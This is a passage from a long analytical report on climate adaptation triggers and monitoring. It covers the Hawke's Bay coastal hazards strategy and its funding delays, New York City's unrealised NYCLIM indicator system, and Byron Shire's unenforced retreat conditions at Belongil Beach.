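But harms like these are rare enough to make some of the numbers unreliable. Suppose a road floods badly in one year out of ten on average, and each year is independent. In any five-year period, there is about an 8% chance that it will flood badly in two or more years and appear to cross the threshold, so the council could end up responding to bad luck. If the risk rises to four years in ten, well past what the residents said they would accept, there is still about a one-in-three chance that a five-year period will contain fewer than two such years, and the council could miss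 the deterioration.

The cause of a flood can also be hard to establish. A cyclone may flood a town from both the river and the sea on the same night, but only the coastal flooding counts toward the threshold. The social thresholds require someone to survey the same communities regularly for decades. The Environment Agency in England struggled to complete even one such survey along the Thames.

The consultants, Traverse Environmental, acknowledged that the thresholds did not reflect the perspectives of local Māori. They said the thresholds needed Māori involvement and testing with the wider community before they could be considered legitimate. The omission is surprising because three Māori organisations sat on the joint committee. The councils were later developing separate frameworks of cultural values with those organisations.

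### Were the triggers ever set?

The planners needed lead times to turn the thresholds into triggers, and Traverse Environmental gave rough figures for Hawke's Bay. Adding sand to a beach takes months to arrange. Building a structure on the shore takes years, mostly for permission and construction, and managed retreat probably takes at least ten years.

These figures show why the last part of the work is so difficult. The pathway for Haumoana ends in retreat, so if the threshold is a road closed for 48 hours more than once in five years, the council would have to know at least ten years beforehand that the road would flood that often. Shorter closures might serve as a signal, but they wouldn't show how many years were left. The council would need a forecast of flooding, which would involve the same uncertainty about the rate of sea-level rise that the invented town faced.

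In the August 2023 version of the report, the signals and triggers were still being developed, as was the monitoring programme that had to follow them. The consultants recommended a public website with an interactive map that would show green for normal, amber for approaching a level and red for reaching one. They also wanted to check which of the councils' existing measurements could be used. FitzGerald reviewed the literature in May 2021 and found some documented trigger points, but he found no case in which planners had developed a full set of signals, triggers and thresholds and used it for natural hazards.

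In August 2024, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, reported on the newly finished strategy and said that Haumoana, Te Awanga, Westshore and Bay View had already passed their trigger points and needed urgent work (*Coastal erosion*, 2024).

This probably isn't a measured trigger in the sense used for the invented town, although it sounds like the first clear case of an authority reaching a trigger. The strategy's list of key reports on hbcoast.co.nz includes one on thresholds and none on signals or triggers. The four places are also among the five whose pathways could begin with something more than the status quo. The planners most likely judged that the first step on those pathways was already due. Given the erosion, they may well have been right, but nobody had set a level in advance and watched an indicator approach it.

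Even so, it was a useful test of what happens next, because the people responsible for the strategy had said publicly that action was due.

### Who should pay?

The councils knew by April 2020 that the strategy would be difficult to carry out. That month the Ministry for the Environment published *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120*, a case study prepared with the Regional Council and with help from staff at the other two councils. Cyclone Gabrielle came almost three years later, so it can't be the original reason for the delay.

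One question was which council should raise the money. All three have some responsibility for natural hazards, but Hawke's Bay Regional Council covers the whole coast, while Napier and Hastings each cover part of it. A report concluded that the Regional Council was best placed to collect rates (the local property tax) and lead the work, and the council then agreed in principle to do so. Councillor Jerf van Beek, who chaired the joint committee, called the decision precedent-setting.

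This settled who would charge for the work, but not how to divide the cost. The owners who benefit from a groyne may not be able to afford it alone, but if the whole region pays, people who live well inland will subsidise houses by the beach. Choosing between these options is a political decision that can't be made from an indicator.

The joint committee adopted a draft strategy in August 2024, held its last meeting on 9 August and handed the work to the Regional Council. In Scoop, committee member Tania Hopmans, who chairs the Maungaharuru-Tangitū Trust, said the strategy would succeed only if its communities supported it. She wanted the Council to work closely with them and with Māori.

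The Council did not immediately budget for the strategy. *What happens next*, on hbcoast.co.nz, attributes this to recent rate increases, the cost of recovering from Gabrielle, recession and inflation. The Council decided it needed to know more about which actions and costs people would accept, so it set up focus groups in Te Awanga, Haumoana, Westshore and Bay View, the four places that had reportedly passed their triggers.

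When Hawke's Bay Regional Council consulted the public in November and December 2025, people agreed that the coast mattered but disagreed about protection and how to share the costs, according to Scoop's *Communities Have Told Regional Council What Matters Most*. The Council followed up with a survey on funding, which it announced in *Community asked how coastal hazard risks should be funded* (2026). The survey received just over 200 responses. A community group is to make recommendations for the 2027 Long Term Plan, which would have to include the preferred works and the rates to pay for them.

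The Council was reasonable to check whether people can afford the works. But the 2027 plan will come about three years after the announcement that action was urgent, and groynes will still need permission and construction after that. Councils revise their long-term plans every three years, so a strategy that misses one revision can easily be delayed until the next. The planners' lead times were too short if they didn't allow for this argument over affordability.

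Van Beek, by then deputy chair of the Regional Council, said in March 2026 that acting in a "staged, considered way" was responsible. That fairly describes adaptive planning, but a council might say the same about any expensive decision it would prefer to postpone. It is hard to tell which a council is doing without an agreed trigger and a deadline for it to respond.

### What the councils have done meanwhile

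The three councils have continued to work on the most urgent risks. They add gravel and sand at Westshore, which matches the first step on that pathway. At Whakarire Avenue, Napier has built a rock revetment, a sloping layer of rock that protects the shore. Hastings has built revetments at Cape View Corner and Clifton, and a wall to protect the lagoon at Te Awanga. It also repairs the beach crest after large swells.

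The strategy's pathway for Clifton starts with the status quo and adds a sea wall only after 20 years, so it doesn't clearly account for the works there. Either the planners already counted the rock as part of the status quo, or Hastings acted ahead of the pathway. The panels wanted groynes at Haumoana and Te Awanga from the start, but the councils' list includes no new ones.

The Regional Council still surveys the beaches, but none of the works on the list is described as a response to an indicator reaching a set level, and several are plainly responses to damage. In this, Hawke's Bay resembles the Netherlands, where measurements were plentiful but poorly connected to decisions.

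### Triggers in other councils' plans

In early 2022, coastal panels in Thames-Coromandel, a North Island district, were preparing shoreline plans for public consultation. Before the plans went to the public, council staff corrected a basic mistake that the method is supposed to prevent. Earlier versions of the pathways had shown the change of course at the threshold, which Thames-Coromandel District Council's *SMP Coastal Panel Meeting 11 Minutes* (2022) acknowledges "would be too late for action". Staff redrew the pathways so that the change came at the trigger.

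Whakatāne District Council went further in one respect by putting its approach into its statutory plan. Lawrence and Bell cite this plan and Marlborough's proposed environment plan as examples of how to embed pathways. The Whakatāne plan divides land at risk from erosion into zones, including one for the current risk and one for the risk by 2060, within an area based on projections to 2100. The zones give owners certainty and are easier to enforce than an informal strategy. But they are based on projections for particular years, so faster erosion than projected would make their boundaries wrong without automatically changing them.

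Researchers have simulated how people and authorities in Tauranga respond to rising water, to try to work out where triggers should be set. According to Lawrence and Bell's summary, soft and hard protection reached their limits at a relative sea-level rise of about 0.3 m, while upgraded infrastructure and policy measures worked between 0.40 m and 0.75 m. Beyond that, only active retreat remained viable. These levels are easier to monitor than community anxiety or road closures, and a council could use them to calculate when to start acting. For example, if retreat took 20 years and the sea rose 10 mm a year relative to the land, retreat would have to start at 0.55 m to be finished by 0.75 m. However, the levels come from a pilot simulation, and the city is not required to act on them.

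### A decade of practice, reviewed by its promoters

*Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten years of the method's use in New Zealand across coasts, floods, infrastructure, conservation and the economy. Three of its seven authors, Judy Lawrence, Rob Bell and Paula Blackett, had also been lead authors of the 2017 guidance. They know the cases well, but they helped to develop and promote the approach they were assessing.

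They start from what they call an implementation gap, in which people have information about the likely effects of climate change but "concrete pre-emptive action is elusive". This is probably the most reliable part of their assessment, because they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure. They present pathways planning as a way to close the gap, but Hawke's Bay used pathways planning and now has an implementation gap too.

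*Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* reports progress in designing monitoring systems, signals and triggers, and in planning retreat in stages. The thresholds in Hawke's Bay support this, since nothing as specific existed there in 2017. But design is only the first of the six steps. A year earlier, Lawrence and Bell had written that a few applications were "now reaching implementation", which suggests that most had not.

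The review also finds that planners have drawn on Māori knowledge and values, but significant opportunities to do so remain. The Hawke's Bay thresholds are an example.

The 2024 guidance has a longer list of obstacles. Some are institutional, such as short projects, entrenched views about how to manage floods, and councils that put short-term functions first. Individuals or communities may block a plan, and monitoring costs money every year. Technical obstacles include poor data and staff who don't know the method or how to use workshop results alongside models. Lawrence and Bell also mention a fear that central government will give councils less help if they act on climate change, which gives councils that believe it a reason to wait even if their indicators are good.

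Most of the remedies they propose involve better preparation: finding champions for the long term, agreeing responsibilities early, involving communities, and using "serious games" in which councillors plan for 100 years and see the consequences. These are sensible and might have helped where people resist the idea itself.

Hawke's Bay does not fit this diagnosis well. The councils there had community panels from the start, workshops on thresholds, several surveys and a formal partnership with Māori organisations, but they still stalled on the cost of the works. Cost is not in the list of barriers, although Lawrence and Bell note elsewhere in the guidance that the scale of the adjustments is unprecedented and existing sources of money are constrained. A reliable share of the funding from central government would probably have helped Hawke's Bay more than another round of engagement.

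### Did Cyclone Gabrielle move more decisions than the indicators?

Cyclone Gabrielle struck the North Island in February 2023, while planners in Hawke's Bay were still moving from setting thresholds to setting triggers. The following month, practitioners met in Wellington to mark ten years of adaptive pathways in New Zealand. Communities and emergency crews were still cleaning up at the time, Lawrence (2023) recalls in *A Decade of Dynamic Adaptive Decision-making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand*.

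On the Hawke's Bay coast, the cyclone led to more work than any indicator had. Hastings District Council repaired beach crests and pumped out water, which it would have had to do under any kind of plan.

Cyclone Gabrielle sped up repairs but probably slowed the long-term strategy, which was meant to reduce the need for them. The recovery used up money and made councillors more cautious about asking ratepayers for more, although disasters often loosen budgets. The Regional Council lists the cost of the recovery among its reasons for going back to residents. It is unclear how much the cyclone slowed the strategy, because the dispute over funding was already well under way.

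New Zealand's way of paying for damage also favours acting after a storm. Lawrence and Bell explain that the public insurance scheme covers residential land against direct damage from events such as storms and coastal floods, but not against gradual losses from sea-level rise, rising groundwater or flooding at the highest ordinary tides. A disaster fund pays for some of the recovery, but councils must fund most preventive work through their own rates and long-term plans. A council that acts on an early trigger may therefore have to pay for work that others would have helped to fund after a disaster.

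At Hahei, on the Coromandel Peninsula, adaptation planning followed storm damage. The Department of Conservation, a national body, manages the tracks to Cathedral Cove, a popular rock arch. Cyclone Gabrielle damaged one of them, the Hahei Short Walk, which has been closed since 2023. After reopening the main track, the Department worked with Māori and the community on an adaptation plan that considered storms, unstable ground and the cost of rebuilding.

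In January 2026 another storm caused landslides across the reserve and disrupted repairs. The Department of Conservation then proposed removing the damaged tracks (*Hahei Short Walk reroute to be focus of community group discussion*, 2026). The proposal was a response to the new damage, but the Department based it on the plan, which helped it decide not to rebuild again.

Retreat can meet public opposition even when no homes are involved. The Department received 33 submissions, and 1,311 people signed a petition against closing the tracks. It still considers repairing the Short Walk unfeasible, but has agreed to discuss a new route with the local residents' association.

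## Did New York City build the indicator system its scientists proposed?

New York City apparently did not build the system. In 2010, scientists advising the city proposed that it monitor a set of climate indicators and agree on the levels that should prompt a decision. In 2019 they named the system NYCLIM and asked the city to choose someone to run it. According to the last known account of its progress, from 2020, a pilot was still being developed. The city did use the same scientists' projections in its programmes and regulations, but the biggest push to protect the coast came from Hurricane Sandy, which flooded the city in October 2012.

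### Advisers with a legal mandate

The New York City Panel on Climate Change is a group of outside experts, many from universities, who advise the city on how its climate may change and how to prepare. The panel's *History of NPCC* dates it to 2008, and the New York City Council's *Local Law 42* (2012) made it permanent. The same law covers a Climate Change Adaptation Task Force, which includes organisations such as the subway operator, the electricity company Con Edison and the Port Authority. The bill, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 834-A* (2012), lists its enactment date as 22 September 2012, five weeks before Sandy, so the panel was not a response to the storm.

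Under New York City's code, the panel's members are unpaid, and the mayor can dismiss them at any time. They must meet at least twice a year to review the science and advise the city. They can recommend a monitoring system, but the city would have to pay for and run it.

In its first report, in 2010, the panel recommended "flexible adaptation pathways" for the city's infrastructure. In New York's version of the pathways idea, the city corrects its policies, or their timing, as evidence comes in. In the report's chapter *Indicators and monitoring*, Jacob, Blake and colleagues (2010) expected indicators to prompt many of these corrections, but they also accepted other reasons for changing course, such as population growth or a new technology.

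### What the panel wanted to monitor in 2010

Jacob and colleagues proposed four categories of indicator: the physical climate, its impacts on the city, the city's adaptation measures, and new research. By including research, they let new projections count as evidence alongside gauge readings, much as the Dutch do.

New York already had plenty of data. The tide gauge at the Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan, has a monthly record going back to 1856, 55 years longer than the Southend record that London uses. A table in the chapter lists 24 possible measures of climate impacts, from sewer overflows to ferry cancellations and the use of swimming pools. Agencies already tracked 22 of them. Beach erosion was one of the two they did not track.

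But the agencies mostly collected these figures for other purposes. The city's transport department, for example, recorded road closures but not whether it had been raining or the road had flooded. Someone would have had to combine the closures with weather data to learn anything about the climate from them. Jacob and colleagues proposed a central facility to do this work and warned that it would take significant resources and staff time.

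The scientists wanted the system to lead to decisions by telling the people responsible when a trigger was close and a choice between pathways was becoming urgent. They wanted scientists and the affected organisations to agree on the trigger levels through a documented process, and "an appropriate body" to set them. They proposed no levels, and thought it unlikely that anyone could soon establish how a change in the climate translates into risk for the city. Until then, the indicators could at least show whether the climate was changing as projected.

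Some of the scientists' proposed indicators concerned the city's own behaviour. One was the number of building permits issued each year in today's coastal flood zones and in areas likely to become flood zones by the 2080s. This would be a good early indicator because it would show the city adding to its future flood damage decades before the flooding. It would also be cheap to collect because the city creates the records itself.

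Jacob and colleagues warned that without organisations that had the knowledge, staff and money for the task, monitoring would be ad hoc or would "lose momentum with time as other concerns come to the public's attention". Their warning proved fairly accurate.

### Seven steps towards a system

In its 2015 report, the panel set out a process for building the system. Solecki and Rosenzweig (2020), in *Indicators and monitoring systems for urban climate resiliency*, list its seven steps:

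1. Meet the people who would use the indicators and find out what they need to decide.
2. Search for data.
3. Draw up a preliminary set of indicators.
4. Present the set to the users for comment.
5. Revise it.
6. Put the system into operation.
7. Evaluate the indicators and analyse the trends.

Both authors had long been involved with the panel. The process is sensible, particularly because it starts from the decisions rather than from whatever data exist. But the first five steps can be completed in meetings and reports, and the sixth is the first that requires the city to commit staff and money for years.

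By 2019 the panel had reached the fifth step. *Indicators and Monitoring* (Blake, Jacob and colleagues, 2019) proposed the New York City Climate Change Resilience Indicators and Monitoring System, or NYCLIM. It gave some guidance on the last two steps but left them to the next panel. NYCLIM would track four kinds of indicator, which differ slightly from the 2010 categories. The examples in the table are from Solecki and Rosenzweig's list of possible indicators.

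| Kind | What it would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Changes that put stress on people and infrastructure | Trend in mean sea level |
| Impacts | The physical and social effects of those changes | Area of land flooded by the sea each year |
| Vulnerability | Who and what would suffer most | Social isolation in flood evacuation zones |
| Resilience | Whether protective measures are making progress | Homes in the floodplain that have adopted flood protection |

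The city had identified five essential sectors: transport, energy, telecommunications, social infrastructure, and water, sewers and waste. The panel worked on only transport and energy, because data on them were easier to get and time was short. Its transport table covered only roads and railways, leaving out bridges, ferries and airports.

Some of the transport indicators would have been useful. Blake and colleagues suggested tracking how often storm floods close major roads such as the Belt Parkway, and how much electricity pumps use to keep roads dry. They also proposed an annual count of subway entrances in the flood zone that have flood protection, out of the total there, which anyone could understand and a subway operator would find hard to explain away.

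The table has columns for the impact, the indicator, how to measure it and the likely source of data, but none for the level at which somebody should act. Nine years after the panel first proposed decision triggers, Blake and colleagues still listed how, and how far, indicators could be linked to decisions as a question for research. New York had not completed the first of the six steps from an indicator to a finished defence.

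Access to data was another obstacle. Blake and colleagues found it hard to get data on system failures from the agencies responsible, and they caution that an agency named as a source may not be able or willing to share its records. Some measurement problems would remain even with good access. Power companies count outages partly from customers' calls, but some people may be unable to call during a power cut, and others call several times about the same one.

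### Two indicators that show the difficulty

The 2019 chapter includes one comparison of measurements with projections. The panel compared the warming trend in Central Park from 1971 to 2017 with its own 2015 projections for the 2020s, which it defines as 2010 to 2039. The low estimate is the 10th percentile of the projections, and the middle range runs from the 25th to the 75th.

| | Observed warming | Low estimate | Middle range |
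|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 1.43°F | 1.5°F | 2.0–2.9°F |
| Winter | 2.42°F | 1.4°F | 2.0–3.2°F |
| Summer | 0.55°F | 1.8°F | 2.1–3.1°F |

Two of the three measurements were below the low estimate, and the summer figure was far below it. Yet the *New York City Panel on Climate Change 2019 Report* (2019) concludes that recent trends in temperature and precipitation are "generally tracking" the projections, and confirms the projections for use in the city's decisions.

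The panel had reasonable grounds for keeping the projections. Less than a third of the projection period had passed by 2017, and Blake and colleagues explained that it was too early to make the proper comparison, which is between averages for two long periods. Replacing the projections because of one run of cool summers would have been a mistake.

Nobody had said in advance how large a difference would matter, so the measurements could hardly have changed anything. A reader can't tell whether a summer trend of 0.2°F, or one of 5°F, would have led the panel to a different conclusion. The panel could have decided beforehand to wait for 20 years of data, or to review its methods if assessments fell outside the range two seasons in a row.

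The panel's main financial indicator, the city's credit rating, has a different weakness. Blake and colleagues recommend tracking it because independent experts assess the city's ability to repay its debts, and climate damage could eventually reduce that ability. But New York's rating had stayed in the AA category since 2007, through the financial crisis and Sandy, and the three main agencies' reports on the city's bonds in December 2017 did not discuss climate change.

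The city's credit rating stayed in the same category after its worst flood in living memory, so it is unlikely to be useful for predicting the next one. The rating mostly measures whether the city can raise taxes and collect federal aid, which is useful to bondholders but of little help in deciding when to build a sea wall. If flooding did lower the rating, the damage would probably already be severe, and borrowing for new defences would cost more.

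### What the city was asked to do, and what followed

The panel's main request was that the city take responsibility for the system and choose one of its agencies and an academic partner to run it. The agency and its partner would handle the data, analysis, staff, funding, and work with communities. In the conclusions of the 2019 report, the panel asked for a pilot with an initial set of indicators as a first step.

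Solecki and Rosenzweig wrote that the panel's scientists and members of the city's task force had a pilot using existing data "under development". Their paper was submitted in November 2019 and accepted a year later, so the description may have been out of date when it was published. They also explained that such systems are fragile because university researchers are seldom equipped or funded to monitor anything for decades, and city agencies can do it only with dedicated money. Some cities funded sustainability indicators in the 1990s but lost interest as other demands arose.

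There seems to be no public record that New York launched NYCLIM, named an agency to run it or chose an academic partner. An agency could have a smaller internal system, but the panel wanted periodic public reports on the trends, and those would be easy to find if they existed.

The 2019 panel left the next panel the job of putting the indicator system into operation, but none of the next panel's six initial workgroups was for indicators. *Climate Risk and Equity* (Balk, Braneon and colleagues, 2024), the introduction to that panel's assessment, lists the workgroups as flooding, health, equity, futures and transitions, climate science, and shared methods. The fourth assessment, *NPCC4* (New York City Panel on Climate Change, 2024), has no chapter on indicators either.

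The panel began at a difficult time for work that needed continuity. The mayor appointed its five leaders in December 2019, just before the pandemic. The mayor's office that worked with them changed its name in April 2021 and again around January 2022. Adam Parris was the office's deputy director for climate science when the panel began, and three other people held that post or a similar one before the assessment was finished. New Zealand's guidance recommends assigning monitoring to a post instead of a person because of this sort of turnover, but in New York the post itself may also have changed.

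The gap remained in 2024. A summary of the assessment's equity chapter, the New York City Panel on Climate Change's *Advancing Climate Justice in Climate Adaptation Strategies for New York City*, reports that data on the city's adaptation projects and resilience investments were limited. It recommends systematic tracking so that residents can learn what is happening in their neighbourhoods. Such tracking is more basic than NYCLIM. A city can list its own projects without climate science, and it needs that list to know how much protection its money has bought.

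According to the same summary, the city has created public dashboards on its progress since 2019 as part of its work on equity. The summary also proposes a new score that combines a neighbourhood's exposure to climate hazards with its residents' social vulnerability and risk of displacement. The score could help the city decide where to act first, but it would be less useful for deciding when to act unless somebody set a level that triggers a specific response. Sheila Foster, the summary's first author, is now one of the panel's three co-chairs, according to the NYC Mayor's Office of Climate and Environmental Justice's *New York City Panel on Climate Change (NPCC)*, so the request for tracking has an advocate in the panel's leadership.

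The New York City Council's *Local Law 149* (2025) repealed the sections of the city's code on a citywide climate adaptation plan and on the adaptation task force, which was the panel's partner in developing the pilot. The law also changed the reporting requirements of the city's office of long-term planning and sustainability, so some of the duties may have moved there, and the repeal doesn't necessarily mean that the city has given up on adaptation. But a future panel that wanted to revive NYCLIM could no longer rely on those sections to provide a partner or a citywide plan that could include it.

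### Possible substitutes

Several other city programmes do some of what NYCLIM was meant to do. The closest to a working example is the Cool Roofs programme, which deals with heat. The city painted roofs white and recorded the area painted, the number of buildings and their electricity use, while scientists measured roof temperatures with and without the paint. A black roof reached 170°F during a heat wave, and white paint made roofs much cooler. Solecki and Rosenzweig present this as a test of the larger system.

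The white-roof evaluation was good and answered a question the city had. But it shows only whether a measure works, which is much easier than showing when the city needs a different one. The effect of paint on a roof is visible in one summer, and the city can compare a white roof with a black one next door, but it can't make a similar comparison for its coastline.

The city has also commissioned the *Climate Vulnerability, Impact, and Adaptation Analysis (VIA)* for the NYC Mayor's Office of Climate and Environmental Justice. A large team from universities, engineering firms and other bodies analysed future climate conditions and their social and economic effects. The panel used much of this work in its 2024 assessment. The VIA improves the city's forecasts and its knowledge of who is vulnerable to floods, but a one-off analysis can't replace regular measurements reported to someone who must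 respond.

A third candidate is the city's hazard mitigation plan. *Climate Change Hazards*, a page from the NYC Mayor's Office of Climate and Environmental Justice, describes the plan as a way to "continuously identify, assess and reduce" risks. The page also lists separate plans for public housing, the waterfront and extreme heat, and the heat plan includes a $100 million programme. Despite having all these plans, the city seems to lack an agreed set of measurements for deciding when one of them needs to change.

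### What Hurricane Sandy changed

Sandy reached New York on 29 October 2012. It killed more than 40 people in the city, flooded subway tunnels and cut off power to much of lower Manhattan. The panel had published its first report more than two years earlier, including a chapter on what to monitor, and its members had been producing projections since 2009. The city already had scientific advice about coastal flooding, and after the storm it also had the money and political will to act on that advice.

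The city responded quickly, and by June 2013 it had published a 438-page rebuilding plan that included measures to raise or protect essential building equipment, such as electrical systems and boilers. The panel issued updated climate information the same year. Federal recovery money later helped pay for flood walls and gates along Manhattan's East Side, among other works. The indicator system, by contrast, took nine years to get from a first chapter to a request for a pilot.

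Residents and community groups also drew up their own resilience plans after Sandy, according to the Regional Plan Association, a research and advocacy group for the New York area. Ten years after the storm, the association was still presenting these plans as an opportunity for the city to take up as more state and federal money became available.

Sandy prompted this action, and it's hard to imagine any indicator prompting the same response. The Battery gauge had recorded a rising sea for over 150 years, but a rise of a few millimetres a year is too small to flood a subway by itself. During Sandy, people saw exactly which tunnels, hospitals and homes the water could reach.

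Federal aid strengthens the tendency to wait for a disaster. Blake and colleagues explain that credit agencies largely assume the federal government will help pay for recovery, even though a city may have to cover costs for years before it is reimbursed. New York therefore has an incentive to wait, similar to that of New Zealand's councils, since a gauge reading would not bring in a federal recovery grant.

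A city that plans around its last disaster can easily prepare for the wrong kind of flood. Sandy's flooding came from the sea, but New York City's next deadly flood came from extreme rain, when the remnants of Hurricane Ida killed 13 people in the city in 2021. The panel then had a workgroup on flooding in general. In 2019 it had recommended that the city find out how much rain causes minor, moderate or catastrophic flooding, which is the information needed to set a trigger.

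### Can design rules replace triggers?

The panel had much more success with its projections than with its indicators. Balk and colleagues report that the city built the 2015 projections into its resilience programmes and regulations. By April 2018 the mayor's office had also issued design guidelines for climate resilience. Under such guidelines, designers should allow for the conditions expected over a structure's whole life instead of relying on past floods.

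As a hypothetical example, suppose the city builds a pumping station in 2030 to last until 2080, and the official projection for that period is a rise of 0.60 m. The designer places the equipment 0.60 m higher than today's flood level would require. If the panel later raises its projection to 0.80 m, the next station with the same end date has to be 0.20 m higher.

Unlike a trigger, this rule doesn't require anyone to notice that the sea has reached a certain level, call a meeting and find the money. The extra height is already part of the cost of each project, so lead time matters less. The rule also applies to hundreds of small decisions that would never justify their own monitoring plan. It may be the better place to start for a city that struggles to keep an indicator system going.

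But the first pumping station stays at its original height. If the sea rises steadily by 0.80 m over the 50 years, or 16 mm a year, it will reach the station's 0.60 m allowance in about 2067, some 12 years before the station is due for replacement. A trigger could prompt the city to raise the equipment in time. If the work takes five years, the city would have to start when the sea had risen by 0.52 m. The design rule has no such trigger, because it applies only when somebody builds or rebuilds. Most of the buildings, tunnels and streets that a flood would reach already exist.

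The rule also relies on a projection that can go out of date. The panel published projections in 2015, confirmed them in 2019 and released new ones for the city's use in the 2024 assessment. A nine-year gap is acceptable if the science changes slowly, but it could be too long if the ice sheets change quickly, and everything built in the meantime would follow the old figure.

Someone also has to choose which projection to use. In 2019 the panel added an extreme scenario in which Antarctic ice melts rapidly and, by the end of the century, daily tides could flood the city more severely than Sandy did. The panel advised the mayor's office to "be aware" of this risk but kept the 2015 projections for decisions. That was a defensible compromise, since designing every building for the worst case would be extremely expensive. The panel also recommended monitoring the sea and studying the ice sheets,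 but it didn't say which results should lead the city to change its design rules.

New defences may also encourage people to build in dangerous places. Blake and colleagues give the example of Miami Beach, which was spending $400 million on higher roads, sewers and pumps. The city had originally planned to prepare for high sea-level rise and monitor the ocean to see when the new works would no longer be adequate. Instead, it built works that dealt only with minor flooding and allowed more development. Counting building permits in future flood zones, as the panel proposed for New York in 2010, would reveal this problem, but a rule about the height of each new building would not.

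Design rules help least with decisions about whole neighbourhoods, because no single building project forces the city to make them. The panel expects monthly tidal flooding to become widespread only in the 2050s or later, but by late in the century it could affect most neighbourhoods right around Jamaica Bay, in Brooklyn and Queens. The panel has advised the city to consider relocating people from some floodplains and building more homes on higher ground. The city could count the days each year when tides flood streets around the bay, and agree now on the number at which it must choose between protecting a neighbourhood and helping its residents move. That number would have to be low enough to leave time for relocation.

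## Have retreat triggers written into permits and plans been enforced?

The clearest case is Byron Shire, on the coast of New South Wales, where retreat triggers have so far not been enforced. Since 1988 the council has approved some beachfront buildings on condition that they are removed once erosion comes within a stated distance. By 2011 erosion had apparently come that close at eight properties on Belongil Beach, but the council knew of no owner who had moved anything. In the Welsh village of Fairbourne, the plan to stop defending the village became tied to a date instead of a distance, and the authorities seem to be backing away from that date long before it arrives.

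### A building with a condition attached

The Byron rule depends on distance from the erosion escarpment, the steep face that waves cut into the front of a dune. Catherine Knight, a council officer, sets out the distances in CoastAdapt's *Byron Shire Council*. They differ across three strips of land, which the council based on a 1978 state government study.

| Strip of land | What the owner may build | Distance from the escarpment at which it must go |
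|---|---|---|
| At risk now | Modular buildings that a four-wheel-drive vehicle can move | 20 m |
| At risk within 50 years | Houses that a four-wheel-drive vehicle can move | 50 m |
| At risk within 100 years | – | 50 m |

As written, this is probably the best trigger in any of the plans. Anyone can check it with a tape measure, and it doesn't depend much on a forecast, because a modular house can be moved at short notice. A Belongil owner needs only enough warning to get the house off the dune before the next few storms, whereas the invented town had to guess how fast the sea would rise over 20 years.

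Planners argue that owners were allowed to build only because the condition was attached. The council could have banned new houses on the dune in 1988, but it let people use the land for as long as it was safe. Byron Shire Council told a federal inquiry that it had permitted limited, temporary housing "strictly on the basis" that owners would relocate it once the hazard materialised. Owners who built or bought on those terms have little reason to be surprised by them.

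But the council attaches the condition only when it approves new building work, so owners of older houses who did no new building never had to accept it.

### What happened when the sea got there

A storm hit Belongil during very high spring tides between 23 and 25 May 2009. It largely destroyed a temporary sandbag wall that the council had built under a consent it gave itself in 2001. At the home of John and Anne Vaughan, the dune face retreated more than 5 m. The Vaughans' contractor began delivering large rocks for a new barrier, and the council went to court to stop the work.

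In *Byron Shire Council v Vaughan, Vaughan v Byron Shire Council* (2009), Judge Nicola Pain of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales sided with the council. She took account of planned retreat, but her main reason was that a barrier in front of one property would probably make erosion worse for the neighbours. A state government engineer had said so, and the Vaughans' own expert, the coastal scientist Ian Goodwin, had said something similar. Her order was temporary, and the two sides later agreed to change it so that the Vaughans could rebuild with sandbags, as Pain recounts in a 2019 lecture, *Current environmental challenges in the Land and Environment Court*.

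The storm therefore led to another wall. This was event-driven action, and it went in the opposite direction from the plan.

The council then measured how far each building stood from the escarpment. It had the results by mid-2011:

| Condition on the property | Properties | Trigger may have been reached | Known to have relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a whole new building | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Covers only an addition, such as a games room or verandah | 7 | 3 | 0 |
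| None | 12 | – | – |

Seventeen structures stood within 20 m of the escarpment, 13 of them within 10 m. The council itself used the cautious wording "may have". After the audit, it wrote to the owners to tell them how far their structures were from the edge. CoastAdapt records no order to move.

Byron got further through the six steps than London, the Netherlands, New Zealand or New York. The council had defined the indicator, measured it and reported it to councillors, and the indicator had very likely reached its trigger level. The process failed at the fifth step, the decision to act.

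Knight considers it a success that owners and planners worked within the rule, since 16 of the 28 properties had some movable building. The rule did change what people built, but it has not yet led anyone to move a building.

### Why enforcing the rule was so hard

The 12 properties without conditions made enforcement awkward. Strict enforcement in 2011 would have removed some of the newest buildings, whose owners had followed the council's instructions, and left older houses beside them. The public would have gained little because there would still have been houses on the land.

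Frohlich, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Towards adaptive coastal management*, studied the legal side through documents and 23 interviews with officials, lawyers, technical experts and others. They found that owners of lawful buildings from before 1988 had existing-use rights, which prevented the council from carrying out a coordinated retreat. To include those houses, the council would have had to pay their current market value, which is a lot of money for a local council on a beach as desirable as Belongil.

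Byron council successfully defended its planning decisions against owners in every court case about planned retreat between 1989 and 2006, according to a conference paper by Knight reported in The Echo's *Planned retreat defendable, say Byron council staff* (2016). But the lessons she drew were about the council's power to restrict development and warn buyers. The cases seem to have tested whether the council could impose the retreat condition, which is much easier than making someone leave.

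### The owners' case

The owners' strongest argument was that the council had helped cause the erosion. In the 1960s and 1970s, the council built an artificial headland with a rock seawall to protect the centre of Byron Bay. The owners say this structure starved Belongil, further along the coast, of sand. Goodwin also listed it as one contributing cause in 2009. If they are right, the council's own works helped bring the escarpment to the trigger distance before the council proposed to enforce the trigger against the owners.

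Byron Preservation Association's *Submission on Barriers to Effective Climate Change Adaptation* (2012), which the owners' lawyers wrote for a national inquiry, adds several objections:

- The council meant to keep or strengthen the wall protecting the town while denying protection to the people who suffered from it.
- State guidance from 1990 had proposed planned retreat for vacant land, and the council was applying it to an existing community.
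- The council had put the economic cost of retreat at more than A$50 million, including lost roads and services, without saying who would pay.
- The houses could not be moved.

The last objection is too sweeping, because the council's audit found movable buildings on more than half of the properties. The association also says the final orders in the Vaughan case showed that the council's position had no legal justification, but the parties agreed to those orders, which did not settle that question. The point about the town wall is much harder to answer, because even if the headland caused only part of the erosion, the council was asking one group to give up their homes after a public work had made their situation worse.

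Planned retreat would also have been expensive for the owners. A draft coastal plan described by Crikey would have required anyone whose home was within 20 m of the escarpment to demolish it and clear away the debris at their own expense.

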